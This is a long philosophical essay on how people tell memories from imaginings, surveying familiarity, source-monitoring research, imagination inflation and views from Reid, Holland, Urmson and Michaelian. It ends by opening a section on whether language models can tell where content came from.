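
### Imagining something until it feels familiar

In the word experiments, the interference is an experimenter's flash, but in ordinary life imagination is a more serious rival to memory. Kind begins with a line from the musical *Hamilton*, whose hero says he imagines death so much that it feels more like a memory. He knows he is imagining it, even though repetition has made the image familiar, so familiarity cannot be what separates his memories from his imaginings.

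R. F. Holland had made the same objection to Russell in 1954. An image may feel familiar because you have often amused yourself by making it up, and you need information other than the feeling to know whether this is the reason.

Kind adds that present experiences often feel familiar too. People who know her well often find her older son familiar when they first meet him, because he looks like her. A house can feel familiar because it has the same layout as the one you grew up in. Someone who has imagined her wedding many times may find the day familiar, though she has never been married before. Familiarity can also have several layers. When Kind rewatches a favourite television episode, the songs and the plot are familiar, and so are the experience of watching it and the points at which she cries.

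Kind still leaves open the possibility that memory has a distinctive feeling. She thinks people usually know directly whether they are remembering, and hopes that a closer study of these layers of familiarity might reveal one that belongs to memory alone. Her examples give little reason to expect this. Each layer she describes could presumably arise from repetition or resemblance, and people can repeat an imagining as often as they like.

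Her examples count decisively against treating familiarity as proof of remembering, but they are a weaker objection to treating it as evidence. People invent most imagined scenes for the first time, so these scenes should not feel especially familiar unless they happen to resemble something they already know.

### Feeling without memory, and memory without feeling

Russell noted that almost everybody has at some time had the illusion that everything happening now has happened before. This is *déjà vu*, a feeling of familiarity without a matching memory, often accompanied by the knowledge that one has never been in the place. The fluency account can explain it fairly easily. Suppose you walk into a strange house and don't notice that it has the same layout as your grandmother's. You take in the rooms more easily than you expected, you see no reason for it, and the house feels familiar. This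 is only a sketch, and déjà vu may have several causes. But it does show that people can have the feeling without believing it, so feeling that something is familiar must be different from judging that it has happened before.

Teroni supposes that the painter has a memory but no feeling of familiarity. The fluency experiments suggest another possibility. Perhaps the farmyard came to him easily and even felt rather familiar, but he had been commissioned to paint an imaginary scene and put the ease down to his own skill. Jacoby and Whitehouse's participants similarly discounted the ease of reading a word when they could see the flash that seemed to explain it. We can't tell from the story whether the painter had no feeling of familiarity or explained it away, and the remedy would be different in each case. If he explained it away, a remark such as "Are you sure you haven't seen this place?"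 might be enough to make him wonder.

A real patient comes closer to having memories without the feeling. *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity* (Klein and Nichols, 2012) describes R.B., a 43-year-old engineer who suffered head trauma and other injuries when a car hit him while he was cycling in 2002. Afterwards he could recall scenes from his earlier life at will, and other people confirmed that the events had happened, but he said that he did not "own" the memories. He could clearly picture himself as a child on the beach with his family, but it was "as if I was looking at a photo of someone else's vacation". He could relive studying with friends in a lounge at MIT, but it felt like imagining a scene his parents had described from their own college days.

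R.B. said he never doubted intellectually that these memories were his, perhaps because they fitted a continuous pattern leading up to the present. Memories formed after the accident felt like his own from the start. His sense of owning the older ones returned one memory at a time, with "no rhyme or reason" to the order, until after about eight months he owned them all.

R.B. lacked a sense of ownership, which may not be the same as familiarity. He did not say that the beach looked new to him. Perrin and colleagues think that he kept the sense that the events were past and had caused his present images, and lost only the sense that they were his. That is hard to reconcile with his remark that the scene at MIT felt like something he was imagining from someone else's description. But Kind mentions that the psychologist Edward Titchener described familiarity itself in terms of warmth, ownership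 and intimacy. If Titchener was right, R.B. had lost at least part of the feeling of familiarity.

One man's descriptions of his own feelings are limited evidence, and Perrin and colleagues note that some researchers dispute Klein and Nichols's account of the case. But if R.B.'s reports are roughly right, a person can recall something accurately without the usual feeling and still identify it as a memory. R.B. did so by reasoning from what he knew about his life, which the painter failed to do.

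### How much the feeling is worth

Higham and Vokey's figures make it possible to calculate how good a sign ease can be. They recorded how often students managed to name the flashed word when it came from the study list and when it was new. If half the words in a test come from the list, we can work out what share of the words that students named were ones they had studied:

| Average length of flash | Studied words named | New words named | Share of named words that were studied |
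|---|---|---|---|
| 15 milliseconds | 7% | 5% | 58% |
| 20 milliseconds | 32% | 23% | 58% |
| 50 milliseconds | 87% | 78% | 53% |
| 250 milliseconds | 97% | 97% | 50% |

When a word is flashed briefly, a student is more likely to name it if they have studied it, so success is some evidence that they studied it. When the flash lasts a quarter of a second, nearly everyone can name every word, studied or not, so success is no longer evidence of study. Success may feel much the same to the student in both cases, but how strongly it indicates earlier study depends on what else could have caused it.

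The same holds for images. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 80% of a man's memories feel familiar, as do 80% of his old daydreams (scenes he has imagined many times), but only 5% of the scenes he invents on the spot. If 100 scenes come to his mind, and 50 are memories, 45 are new inventions and 5 are old daydreams, about 46 will feel familiar, and 86% of those will be memories. If he is a habitual daydreamer, with the same 50 memories but 25 new inventions and 25 old daydreams, about 61 will feel familiar and only 65% of those will be memories, so the same feeling is much weaker evidence that he is remembering.

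Knowing about the other causes of familiarity helps if the person remembers them at the right moment. In *Becoming Famous Overnight*, Jacoby, Brown and colleagues (1989) had participants read the names of people who were not famous. Participants mistook some of these names for famous ones when tested a day later, but not when tested immediately. Presumably, in the immediate test, they could still recall reading the names in the experiment and knew why they seemed familiar. By the next day, some names still seemed familiar, but participants no longer remembered reading them.

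When a memory has lost its details, the person who has it depends more on familiarity and is less able to check where that familiarity came from. Russell was right that the feeling gives no knowledge of the past by itself, but someone may still do well to trust it if he has in fact met most of the things that feel familiar to him. Hume's liar can no longer rely on the feeling for the one story he keeps telling, but it may still be reliable for his other memories.

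## Views on which remembering needs no inner sign

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a feature of a present state, such as faintness, missing detail or familiarity, that a person could notice and take as a sign that the state is a memory. R. F. Holland attacked this search in "The Empiricist Theory of Memory" (1954), and one of the people he criticized replied two years later under the same title.

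### Holland's castle

Furlong's (1956) reply, *The empiricist theory of memory*, begins by summarising Holland's attack. Holland criticised Hume, Bergson, Russell and several of their successors, including Furlong, for seeking a feature of experience that separates remembering from imagining. He thought they had modelled memory too closely on perception and so neglected memories that involve no image. He also thought they had conceded too much to the sceptic by treating every judgement as dependent on memory. In the ordinary sense of "remember", people just know that grass is green and do not remember it.

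In Holland's main example, as Hoerl retells it, someone asks you to imagine a Norman castle, and you picture Caernarvon Castle, which you once visited. That satisfies the request. The person then adds that the castle must be made up. You picture one and are sure that you invented it, until a friend shows you a photograph of Caernarvon and reminds you that you went there. So you can fail at this second task without noticing, but you cannot think that you are succeeding while also believing that you are picturing a castle you have seen.

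Holland asked why nobody can freely invent a castle while taking it to be one he has seen before. He thought nothing in the image could explain this, because the difficulty is the practical one of carrying out such a project. He concluded that remembering and imagining are, at least in the central cases, activities with different goals, whereas the empiricists had treated them as images that simply turn up and that we then have to sort.

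The example does not prove this much. If people relied on an inner sign, anyone who noticed it would also stop believing he had invented the castle, so we should expect the impossibility on either view. You also knew what your task was and still got the origin of the castle wrong, as Martin and Deutscher's painter did with his farm.

Furlong answered with a sign of his own. He said he could tell that he was remembering because the incident came to him "forcibly, independent of my will" and he could not alter its details. There is some support for this in Noordhof's observation, in *Relationism about Memory?*, that people have much less control over how a past event comes back to them than over how they arrange an imagined scene. But imaginings can also resist the will, as when someone cannot get rid of a frightening fantasy.

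Hoerl makes a related point against Nicola Clayton and James Russell, who hold that remembering means re-experiencing a scene from a particular position and, if it was a sequence of events, in an order the person did not choose. If Jake says he remembers a goal but has no idea where he was sitting in relation to it, they doubt that he is re-experiencing it. Hoerl gives the example of someone loosening a rusty screw who reminds himself which way is anticlockwise by picturing something turning. He has to picture it from some position and cannot choose the order of the movement, but he need not be thinking of any past event.

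### Reid and direct knowledge

Reid had a different reason for thinking that people do not identify memories by inspecting them. Locke had written that the mind revives its old ideas and, as it were, paints them anew. Reid objected, in the third of his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), that a painter needs something to copy. The mind could not repaint an old idea unless it already remembered what the idea was like, so Locke's explanation of remembering relied on remembering. Even a perfect copy would not help, because it would exist now and contain nothing to connect it with the past. Reid asked, "What mark does it bear of the date of its archetype?" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity*).

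Reid himself held that remembering is conceiving a past event and believing that it happened to oneself. The belief is part of the memory, not a conclusion drawn from it. The person remembers the event itself, not an image of it or their earlier experience of it.

Reid believed that he had washed his hands and face that morning, and the only reason he could give was that he remembered it distinctly. He rejected the suggestion that we trust memory because it has proved reliable. He replied that few people have ever thought of this reason, and that those who have must already have trusted their memories to know how reliable they had been. He regarded memory as a basic faculty that nobody can explain. He thought our knowledge of the past is no less mysterious than direct knowledge of the future would be, and that we have one and not the other only because God made us that way.

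Hamilton (2003), in *'Scottish commonsense' about memory*, defends the core of this account against what he takes to be an opposing consensus. He argues that people's judgements about their own pasts, like their perceptual judgements, are spontaneous and involve no inference.

Reid's view describes ordinary remembering well. Someone who remembers breakfast does not usually examine a mental image and then decide that breakfast took place. But a spontaneous judgement can still depend on a cue. The flashed words in Jacoby and Whitehouse's experiments changed people's judgements without conscious reasoning. Reid may therefore be wrong that nobody can explain how we come to have memory beliefs, even if he is right that we have no further *reason* for them.

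Reid also does little to explain mistakes. He allowed that when a memory is indistinct, a man will admit that it could have failed him. But he thought that every sane adult believes whatever he distinctly remembers, and that only infants and people with mental disorders might confuse remembering with imagining. The painter is a sane adult whose picture is detailed and accurate. Reid could reply that the painter is not remembering, because he lacks the belief. This reply classifies the painter's state, but it doesn't explain why a childhood visit that shaped his picture so precisely failed to produce the belief, when a visit last week would have produced it at once.

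### Remembering as a relation to the past

Dorothea Debus and other recent philosophers have developed Reid's idea by analogy with a theory of perception. On that theory, a person who sees a tree is related to the tree itself, which is part of what makes the experience the way it is. A hallucination of a tree involves no such relation, so it is a different kind of experience even if the person cannot tell. Similarly, on their view, a person who remembers the look on a friend's face at dinner is aware of that face and that look, and these shape what the remembering is like, whereas imagining a face involves no such relation.

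Noordhof reports two motives for the view. Memory has a certain authority. If you remember that your friend looked shocked, you have good grounds for believing it unless you have reason to doubt your memory. Memory also lets people think about particular things as "that face" or "that tree", without a description to pick them out. Both facts seem easier to understand if remembering puts us in touch with the thing itself.

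One objection is that the dinner is over, and nobody can stand in a relation to something that no longer exists. Noordhof thinks supporters can answer this by comparing memory to seeing a star that has already burned out. The light left the star long ago, but the star can still help determine what your experience is like. Memory differs only in that the delay is longer.

The painter poses a more serious difficulty, because he saw the farm and it shaped his picture, yet he cannot tell that it did. Supporters of the view can reply that people usually notice the difference between remembering and imagining but sometimes fail to, as with a perfect hallucination. Teroni asks what the painter should have noticed. Memory images can be as blurred or unstable as any others, and they are not labelled as memories.

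One answer is that memories seem to concern particular things. M. G. F. Martin (not the Martin who co-wrote the painter example) argued that recalling an event presents that very event, whereas an image by itself shows only something of a certain kind. Teroni replies that imagination can be about particular things too. Cecilia can imagine her own mother, not just some woman, travelling to Mars. He allows that particular events may be different, since an imagined event seems to be a particular one only because the person has decided that it is. But many memories are not of particular events. Marcel may remember swimming in the pool without remembering any one swim, and most memories of facts involve no image at all.

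Noordhof himself prefers a version in which the person represents the past event, partly because memories do not seem to present their objects in the way that perceptions do. One of his examples raises another problem for using the relation to the past to explain how people identify memories. He remembers the look on a companion's face when he dunked his bread in the finger bowl and was about to eat it. He also pictures the companion's knife and fork, but he may be basing these on his memory of his own. If people could feel the relation to the past, he should notice a difference between the face, which he remembers, and the cutlery, which he has filled in, but people usually notice no such difference.

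Supporters still have one good reply, which is that someone who really remembers may be able to tell that he is right, even though someone who only seems to remember cannot tell that he is wrong. Similarly, a person who is awake knows that he is awake, even though a dreamer may be unable to tell that he is dreaming. So the existence of false memories does not by itself show that nobody ever knows that he is remembering. But the reply does not explain how anyone does know, and it does not help with the painter, who is wrong although the farm really did shape his picture.

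### Knowing what one is doing

In 1967, J. O. Urmson developed Holland's suggestion that remembering is an activity. He thought the empiricists had confused two senses of "imagine". When we worry that someone has only imagined an event, we may mean that his memory is faulty, or that he is deliberately making something up, as a storyteller does. No inner sign could settle whether a memory is faulty, and nobody needs a sign to know whether he is making up a story, because he knows what he is trying to do.

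Urmson thinks this knowledge consists in knowing what would count as success. In a 1971 note that Bernecker quotes, he gives the example of someone picturing a three-legged monster with eleven eyes. We can complain that the eyes do not look much like eyes, but not that the person has never seen such a creature. If the person were trying to remember an animal from the zoo, the second complaint would be fair.

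Urmson could also say that the painter is recollecting the farm, if this means only that his visit explains the picture. The painter would still be right that he is inventing a scene. Similarly, a philosopher might groan and ruffle his hair in arguments exactly as his old teacher did, yet indignantly deny imitating him. If we said he was imitating his teacher "unconsciously", we would be offering a hypothesis about where the habit came from, not describing anything he set out to do.

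This is the best explanation so far of why the painter does not suspect that he is remembering. He was commissioned to paint an imaginary scene, set out to produce one, and took the result to be what he had intended. Someone who pictured the same farmyard while trying to recall his childhood would probably have taken it for a memory.

But people often remember without trying, as when a smell or a remark brings back a scene and they recognise it as a memory. Teroni objects that the activity account must explain these cases in some other way, and that this explanation might also cover deliberate remembering. Someone might reply that a person can begin to treat an unbidden image as answerable to the past, for example by wondering which summer it was. He can, but normally because he already takes it for a memory. If he did this with a daydream, he would be treating it as a memory.

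The other difficulty is that trying to remember is not the same as remembering. Bernecker notes that Furlong made this point against Urmson in 1970. The students who wrote down *sleep* in Roediger and McDermott's experiment knew that they were trying to recall the words on the list, but *sleep* was not on it. Teroni takes the objection further. If you are trying to remember the capital of Guinea, "Accra" might come to mind and you reject it, then "Conakry" and you accept it. You had the same intention throughout, so it cannot explain why you treated the two names differently.

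Knowing one's aim does not reveal whether one has achieved it, and Urmson never claimed that it could. But his two questions leave out a third, which the painter should have asked, about whether a scene that has just come to mind came from his own experience or from his imagination. A person may know what he is trying to do, and not be worried about accuracy, and still wonder about this.

Bernecker adapts Urmson's idea by placing the aim in the mechanism instead of the person. He holds that a memory differs from a dream or a fantasy because the process that produced it has the function of tracking the truth, whatever the person intends, so his view also covers unbidden memories. He accepts that people can know that a state is a memory and not a dream only *given* that it is accurate. Even this seems to credit them with too much knowledge. Urmson's storyteller knows immediately that he is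 telling a story because the aim is his own, but nobody knows in that way what function the process behind an image has.

Hoerl also suggests that a scene seems past because remembering an event draws on knowledge of how things have changed since. He might remember visiting the *Mona Lisa* while he lived in Paris, without being able to tell one visit from another. He remembers the visits as past, and not just what the painting looks like, because he knows that he has since left Paris and lived elsewhere. People plausibly use such knowledge all the time. But he could also imagine a visit during those years that he never made, and the same knowledge would place it in the past just as firmly.

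### Memories that describe their own origin

A memory may need no separate sign because it also represents where it came from. Teroni attributes to Dokic and David Owens the view that remembering an event involves both the thought that it happened and the thought that one knows this because one learned it in a certain way. In a passage that Bernecker quotes, Fernández puts the point in terms of causes: episodic memories "represent themselves as coming from past perceptions of objective facts".

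Psychology offers some support for this. Many studies, following Endel Tulving's work in 1985, have asked people whether they "remember" something or just "know" it. People tend to say they remember when they think they can identify the source. For example, someone who can trace the fact that Conakry is the capital of Guinea to a geography lesson at primary school will claim to remember it, while someone who can state only the fact will claim to know it.

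However, people can imagine or suppose anything they can remember, including a claim about where something came from. You can suppose that you learned about Conakry at school without remembering any such lesson. So adding a second fact about a geography lesson does not explain how you recognise the fact about Conakry as a memory, because we then have to ask how you recognise the second fact as a memory.

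Fernández could answer that a person who remembers accepts the thought, whereas a person who merely entertains it does not. This distinction is fair, but it puts the difference in how the person takes the content rather than in the content itself. Teroni draws the same conclusion and uses it to argue for his own view, that a person who remembers takes the content as familiar.

Teroni also points out that people recognise many facts, such as that Napoleon crossed the Alps, as memories when they have no idea where they learned them. They can sometimes infer a source, but by then they have usually recognised the memory already.

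The account does better at explaining what is wrong with some false memories. If Dokic's memory of flying on Concorde represents itself as coming from the flight, it misrepresents its own history, because it comes from what his parents later told him. But the account does not explain how Dokic could have detected the error, and presumably he could have done so only by learning about the conversation with his parents.

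### No ground and no guarantee

Andrew Naylor took a more radical position in 1985. According to Teroni, he held that the ability to identify memories is groundless, meaning that it does not rest on any cue available to the person. Teroni dismisses this view somewhat hastily, without arguing against it. Most people can say whether their legs are crossed without looking down or identifying a sensation they relied on. Recognising a memory might be similar. That would explain why people often struggle to say how they know that they are remembering, and it would fit the historian of the Napoleonic wars, who feels hardly any familiarity.

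A groundless ability in this sense can still depend on processes in the brain. A match signal like the one Hintzman's model computes could lead a person to judge that he has encountered something before, without his being aware of the signal. The interesting questions would then be what that process responds to and when it goes wrong. The view also cannot be true of every memory, because R.B., the injured cyclist, identified his memories by reasoning and was aware of doing so.

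Bernecker accepts that people may have cues that they are remembering, but denies that any cue guarantees it. He came to this view through an earlier problem about how people know their own thoughts. According to *externalism*, what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Whether a woman is thinking about water, for example, may depend on which substance was around her when she learned the word. This seems to imply that she must investigate her surroundings to find out what she is thinking. The philosopher Tyler Burge replied that when she thinks "I am thinking that water is wet", that thought contains the thought that water is wet. The same factors fix the content of both, so she cannot be wrong about what she is thinking.

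Bernecker thinks this works only for content. The woman can know for certain that her thought is about water being wet, but she cannot be certain from introspection alone that she *believes* it rather than merely considering it or hoping it is so. Similarly, he thinks a person can know by reflection what scene he has in mind, but not whether it came from memory, imagination or some other source.

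Many readers will find the first half of this comparison harder to accept than the second. Someone who hopes that her train is on time does not normally wonder whether she might believe it instead. If people know directly whether they hope or believe something, the parallel counts against Bernecker, but his view of memory does not depend on it. He defines memory by its causes, and reflecting on a scene does not reveal what caused it.

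Bernecker can also easily explain the case of the painter, because on his account remembering requires neither knowledge nor belief. The painter remembers the farm without being in a position to know that he does. This position is modest and probably correct, because it denies only that people can identify their memories by reflection in *every possible* situation. Bernecker leaves the question of how well they do in actual situations to evidence of another kind.

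### Ordinary success and ordinary error

Reid, the relational theorists and Urmson all reject premise 2 of the original argument, that the rememberer has only the present state to go on. Reid and the relational theorists add the past event itself, and Urmson adds the person's knowledge of what he is trying to do. Naylor and Bernecker instead deny that a memory must give the rememberer proof of its origin. Fernández, Dokic and Owens add something to the present state, but an imagining could have the same content, so the addition cannot prove the state's origin.

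All of these views can therefore avoid the conclusion that remembering is impossible to recognise, but they have more trouble explaining how people succeed and fail at recognising it. Roediger and McDermott's students accepted most of the missing words, such as *sleep*, but hardly any unrelated ones. They had heard neither kind of word, so no relation to a past event can explain the difference. They were trying to do the same thing with every word, so their intentions cannot explain it either. Reid would have to say that their constitution made them believe one and not the other. Fernández could say that *sleep* seemed to come from the list, but he would then need to explain why the unrelated word did not. Naylor could say that the students were not aware of what influenced them, and Bernecker that nothing guaranteed they would be right. Even if both are correct, some difference between the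 words must have led the students to accept one and reject the other.

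## Judging where a memory came from by several clues

Roediger and McDermott's students may have accepted *sleep* because they had thought of it while listening, and later mistook the thought for a word they had heard. They had not thought of the unrelated words. On this explanation, the students wrongly estimated where a memory came from. Psychologists call making such estimates *source monitoring*. In 1981 Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed a theory of reality monitoring, which covers only how people distinguish what they perceived from what they imagined. In 1993 Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay extended it to other sources, such as which friend told you a joke.

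### Clues instead of a label

Johnson and Mitchell write in the encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* that a memory usually has no tag that identifies its source. People judge the source by comparing the memory's features with what they expect of memories from different sources. Memories of perceived events tend to have more sensory detail and more information about time and place than memories of imagined events, which tend to have more traces of mental effort. For example, if you remember deciding what colour to make a house, you probably imagined the house. You can also consider whether the memory fits with other things you know. A clear memory of a conversation is suspect if you have never met the other person.

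None of these clues is decisive, because memories from any one source vary widely. For example, people remember some dreams more vividly than some waking events.

Experimenters can mislead people by changing a single clue. *Discriminating memories for actual and imagined taste experiences* describes an experiment in which blindfolded people tasted four common fruits and imagined tasting four others, concentrating on either a few or many of each fruit's sensory qualities. A week later they read the names of 12 fruits and judged whether they had tasted each one, imagined it or done neither. They could tell the tasted fruits from the imagined ones when they had concentrated on only a few qualities, but they tended to think they had tasted the fruits they had imagined with many.

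Finke, Johnson and Shyi (1988) mention a similar finding that people had more trouble distinguishing words they had imagined from words another person had spoken if they had imagined them in that person's voice instead of their own. Finke and his co-authors also expected that an image would be easier to recognise later as imaginary if someone had worked hard to form it.

The misleading detail can come from a different event. Henkel and Franklin found in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects* that people were more likely to say they had seen an imagined object if it resembled one they had seen, and they made more of these errors when it resembled several. According to *Cross modal confusions between perceived and imagined events*, hearing something related can also lead people to claim they saw what they had only imagined.

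### Quick and careful judgements

People make most of these judgements quickly, without deliberating. They may slow down when a mistake could have serious consequences, for example when deciding whether they took their medicine or only thought about taking it. The slower judgement often draws on further memories. In an example from Johnson and Mitchell, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, but then recalls that Frank was out of town at the time.

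*Cross modal confusions* reports fewer errors when people considered possible sources or evaluated the features of their memories more carefully. Johnson and Mitchell list several things that increase errors, including distraction during the original event, similar sources, and too little time to judge. They also stress that right and wrong judgements come from the same mechanisms, so a mistake need not be due to inattention. Someone can attend closely to an imagined fruit and still judge that he tasted it, because its features are more typical of a fruit he tasted.

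### How weak clues add up

Suppose that half the scenes that come to a man's mind are memories and half are inventions, so that before he considers any clues the odds are even. One scene has three features. It fits closely with what he knows about his life, which (to invent some numbers) is three times as common among memories as among inventions. It has a lot of sensory detail, which is twice as common among memories. It has a definite time and place, which is also twice as common. If the clues are independent, meaning that within each group a scene with one of them is no more likely to have another, he can multiply:

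1 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 12

The odds are 12 to 1 that the scene is a memory, a probability of 12/13, or about 92%. He would have reached only 75% using the best clue alone, and 67% using either of the others alone.

Now suppose that the scene is forty years old and has lost its detail and its setting. If their absence is no evidence either way, only the first clue remains, and the probability falls to 75%, so he would be wrong about one such scene in four.

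But their absence can be evidence that a scene was invented. Suppose that 60% of recent memories and 30% of recent inventions have rich detail, and that the same percentages have a definite setting. Then 40% of memories and 70% of inventions lack each feature. If a scene that he thinks happened last week has neither, the odds that it is a memory fall to 3 × 4/7 × 4/7, which is almost even, so the two missing features cancel the first clue. For a scene from forty years ago, he should expect both features to be missing whether he lived through it or made it up at the time. Hobbes's visitor to the foreign city therefore needs some idea of how old his image would be before he can interpret its missing features.

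Clues are seldom independent. A sharp image, for example, will often have both rich detail and a definite setting. Suppose that 80% of the memories with rich detail also have a definite setting, as do 60% of the inventions with rich detail. Then 48% of all memories have both features, compared with 18% of all inventions. Together the two features favour memory by about 2.7 to 1, instead of the 4 to 1 they would give if they were independent. The overall odds are then 8 to 1, or an 89% chance that the scene is a memory. If every scene with one feature also had the other, the second would add nothing, and the odds would be 6 to 1, or 86%.

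A person is more likely to misjudge where a memory came from when all the clues have a single cause. A photograph of a family holiday can give someone who stayed at home a scene that is detailed, has a definite setting and fits what he knows about his family. He would be wrong to treat these as three separate pieces of evidence that he was there, because all three come from the photograph.

The same arithmetic can explain why Martin and Deutscher's painter thinks he invented the farm. He has accepted a commission for an imaginary scene, and perhaps only one in ten of the scenes he paints for such commissions comes from a particular place he has seen. The odds that he is remembering the farm therefore start at 1 to 9. The detail in his image doubles them to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. He has forgotten so much of that part of his childhood that nothing else in his memory connects with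 the farm. He is wrong to think he invented it, but his conclusion is reasonable given his evidence.

### Ratings of real memories

In 1988 Johnson and three colleagues tested whether real memories have such features more often than imagined ones. They asked people to think of an event from their lives and one they had only imagined, such as a dream, and to rate both on a questionnaire. The real events received higher ratings for sensory detail, setting, and how many other memories supported them. The differences were smaller for childhood events than for recent ones, as we would expect if fading removes some of the clues.

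A second study asked people how they knew whether an event had happened. For real events, people tended to mention features of the memory and other memories that supported it, while for imagined events they tended to give reasons why the event could not have happened.

Everyone who gave these ratings already knew which event was real, and people may describe an event as more detailed because they believe it happened. Mather, Henkel and Johnson (1997), in *Evaluating characteristics of false memories*, avoided much of this problem by using word lists like Roediger and McDermott's, which lead people to believe sincerely that they heard a word that was not on the list. People still reported less auditory detail for these words than for the words they had heard, and remembered fewer feelings and reactions. This is good evidence against the stronger form of premise 3, that no feature is more common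 among memories than among inventions.

### Imagining an action until one seems to have done it

If people rely on detail and lack of effort to recognize a memory, they should sometimes mistake an action they have repeatedly imagined for one they performed. Each time someone imagines the same action, the image may become more detailed and easier to form, and so more like a memory of having done it.

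Goff and Roediger (1998) tested this in *Imagination inflation for action events*, using two experiments with three sessions each. In the first session, participants heard simple instructions such as "Break the toothpick". They carried out some of the actions, imagined carrying out others, and only heard the rest. In the second session, ten minutes, a day, a week or two weeks later, they imagined performing actions one, three or five times. Some of these actions came from the first session and some were new. In the final session, participants had to pick out the actions from the first session and say whether they had performed, imagined or only heard each one then.

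The more often people imagined an action in the second session, the more likely they were to claim falsely that they had performed it in the first. This happened both with actions they had only heard about in the first session and with actions that had not come up in it. Psychologists call this effect *imagination inflation*.

*Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?* reports the same kind of error outside the laboratory. On a walk around a campus, participants either performed some actions and imagined performing others, or watched the experimenter perform some and imagined the experimenter performing others. Some of the actions were ordinary and others were bizarre, like the one in the title. The next day they went on a second walk, with some of the same actions and some new ones. Two weeks later, participants claimed that actions they had imagined just once had really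 happened, including some bizarre ones. A bizarre action fits poorly with what people know about everyday behavior, which would normally suggest that it was only imagined. But the participants knew that people had done such things in the experiment, so bizarreness was no longer good evidence of imagination.

Imagination inflation supports the theory, but it does not show which clue is responsible. Repeatedly imagining an action also makes it more familiar, and someone who finds it very familiar might conclude that he performed it. *Imagination and Memory*, a review of such experiments, reports evidence that both familiarity and confusion about the source contribute. Whichever contributes more, after five rounds of imagining, an action may come to mind just as easily whether or not the person performed it, so ease no longer helps him tell the difference, and he does not notice this.

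### Michaelian's answer

In his book *Mental Time Travel* (2016), the philosopher Kourken Michaelian applied source monitoring to the question of how people know that they are remembering. He thinks that remembering is a kind of imagining directed at one's own past, and that it need not draw on a trace of the event. He therefore needs an account of how people recognise memories that doesn't rely on their detecting a trace.

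Michaelian distinguishes two tasks. One is to work out where remembered information came from, such as whether you saw the knife at the scene of a crime or heard about it afterwards. The other, which he calls the "process problem", is to tell whether you are remembering or imagining something that might have happened. He thinks people solve it much as they judge sources, by monitoring several features of their mental activity, none of which is conclusive alone. These can include how vivid the scene is, how freely they can alter it, and whether they set out to remember.

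Philosophers had proposed most of these features before, each as *the* difference between memory and imagination. Michaelian needs the features only as evidence, so the counterexamples to those proposals do not count against him. This part of his account does not depend on his view that remembering is a kind of imagining, so someone who agrees with Martin and Deutscher that a memory requires a trace can also accept it.

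It leaves open how people come to know which features go with memory. Bernecker argued that nobody can find out by reflection that real memories feel familiar more often than fantasies do. The same is true of detail, setting and ease.

### Learning to recognise a memory

*Mnemicity* (Mahr, van Bergen and colleagues, 2023) argues that people learn from one another much of how to judge a memory's source. The paper uses "mnemicity" to mean the quality a scene has when a person treats it as a memory and not as something imagined. *How to Become a Memory* (2024) likewise attributes the distinction between memories and imaginings to people's monitoring of their own minds, and denies that the two differ fundamentally in structure.

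Mahr and colleagues distinguish judging that one is remembering from judging that something really happened. If a friend describes a robbery she witnessed, you may picture it and believe it happened without thinking that you remember it. People who learn that an event they remember never happened often still feel that they remember it, and conclude that it must have been a dream. The distinction matters for the painter because he could believe a stranger who told him that the farm exists and still think that his picture matched it by coincidence.

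They suggest that children have three things to learn. A child must first learn to tell the feelings that come with remembering from other feelings. Adults help by setting tasks that call for either imagining or remembering. "Draw a cat" encourages a child to imagine, while "draw the cat we saw this morning" encourages her to remember. She must then learn what these feelings mean. A parent who was there might tell her that the cat had no black marks, and she learns that she imagined them. Finally, she has to learn how to tell others that she remembers, and when a claim such as "I was there" will persuade them.

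This would explain where the missing evidence comes from. McAlister and his co-authors could train programs to tell stored states of a Hopfield network from spurious ones because they had labelled the examples. A child's parents saw the same cat, so their corrections give her evidence about her memories that she could not get by reflection. She can later rely on the same clues when nobody is there to correct her. A fallible inner sign and a parent's corrections might be enough for people to learn to distinguish memory from imagination, though Holland's opponents thought the sign had to be infallible.

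The evidence for the proposal is suggestive but indirect. Mahr and colleagues cite many studies showing that young children come to remember their own experiences more richly when their mothers talk about the past with open questions and added detail, rather than closed questions. But a child who remembers more is not necessarily better at telling which of her memories are real, and talkative families may also differ in other ways. Mahr and colleagues say research on the origins of the ability is at an early stage, and they consider the rival possibility that people inherit a specialised mechanism which treats scenes as memories once they are vivid and detailed enough. In that case, other people would mainly supply the words "remember" and "imagine".

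Their argument about the purpose of the ability is stronger. A rat planning its way through a maze must not confuse imagining that it has reached the food with having reached it. It has little use for a separate judgement about whether it learned something firsthand, because everything it knows about the maze comes from its own experience. But people learn a great deal about the past from each other. If you believe that Ariel cheated on Ada only because someone told you, Ariel's denial should move you more than if you had seen it yourself.

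Mahr and colleagues also reply to Urmson, who thought that people know whether they are remembering because they know what they set out to do. They argue that people must be able to distinguish remembering from imagining before they can set out to remember. This is right if someone intends specifically to recall their own experience. But a small child can try to find out where she left her shoes, and may succeed by remembering, before she has any idea that she is remembering.

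### Can an inference feel immediate?

The usual objection to this account is that it is too indirect to meet Teroni's immediacy constraint. People thinking about breakfast don't stop to ask what would best explain their mental image of toast.

But an inference can be fast and unnoticed. People hear that a car is coming from the left because their brains compare the sounds reaching the two ears, but they notice only where the car is. Johnson and Mitchell's quick judgements could work the same way. The experiments give some reason to think they do, since changing the clues changes what people seem to remember. The people who had imagined fruit in detail presumably did not consciously reason that anything so detailed must have been in their mouths.

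This reply brings the theory closer to Teroni's own view of how familiarity arises, but the two still differ over whether familiarity is enough. Goff and Roediger's participants had to say whether they had performed, imagined or only heard about breaking a toothpick. All three could make the action familiar, so a person needs another clue, such as how the toothpick felt when it snapped, to choose between them.

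Source monitoring is less convincing as an account of how people remember facts. Someone who remembers that Napoleon died in his bed may have no sensory detail and no idea when or where he learned it. Johnson and Mitchell suggest that people attribute thoughts like this to general knowledge, inference or belief. That attribution is correct in this case, but a lucky guess also lacks sensory detail and a setting. The remaining clues are how easily the thought came and how well it fits with what else the person knows, and a plausible guess can also come easily and fit well.

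## What a language model stores, and whether it can tell where content came from

Like people, language models can mistake a plausible guess for a fact they have learned. But a model, unlike a person, can reread the original if it is still in the context window. Whether a model can tell where content came from therefore depends partly on where that content is stored.

### Three stores

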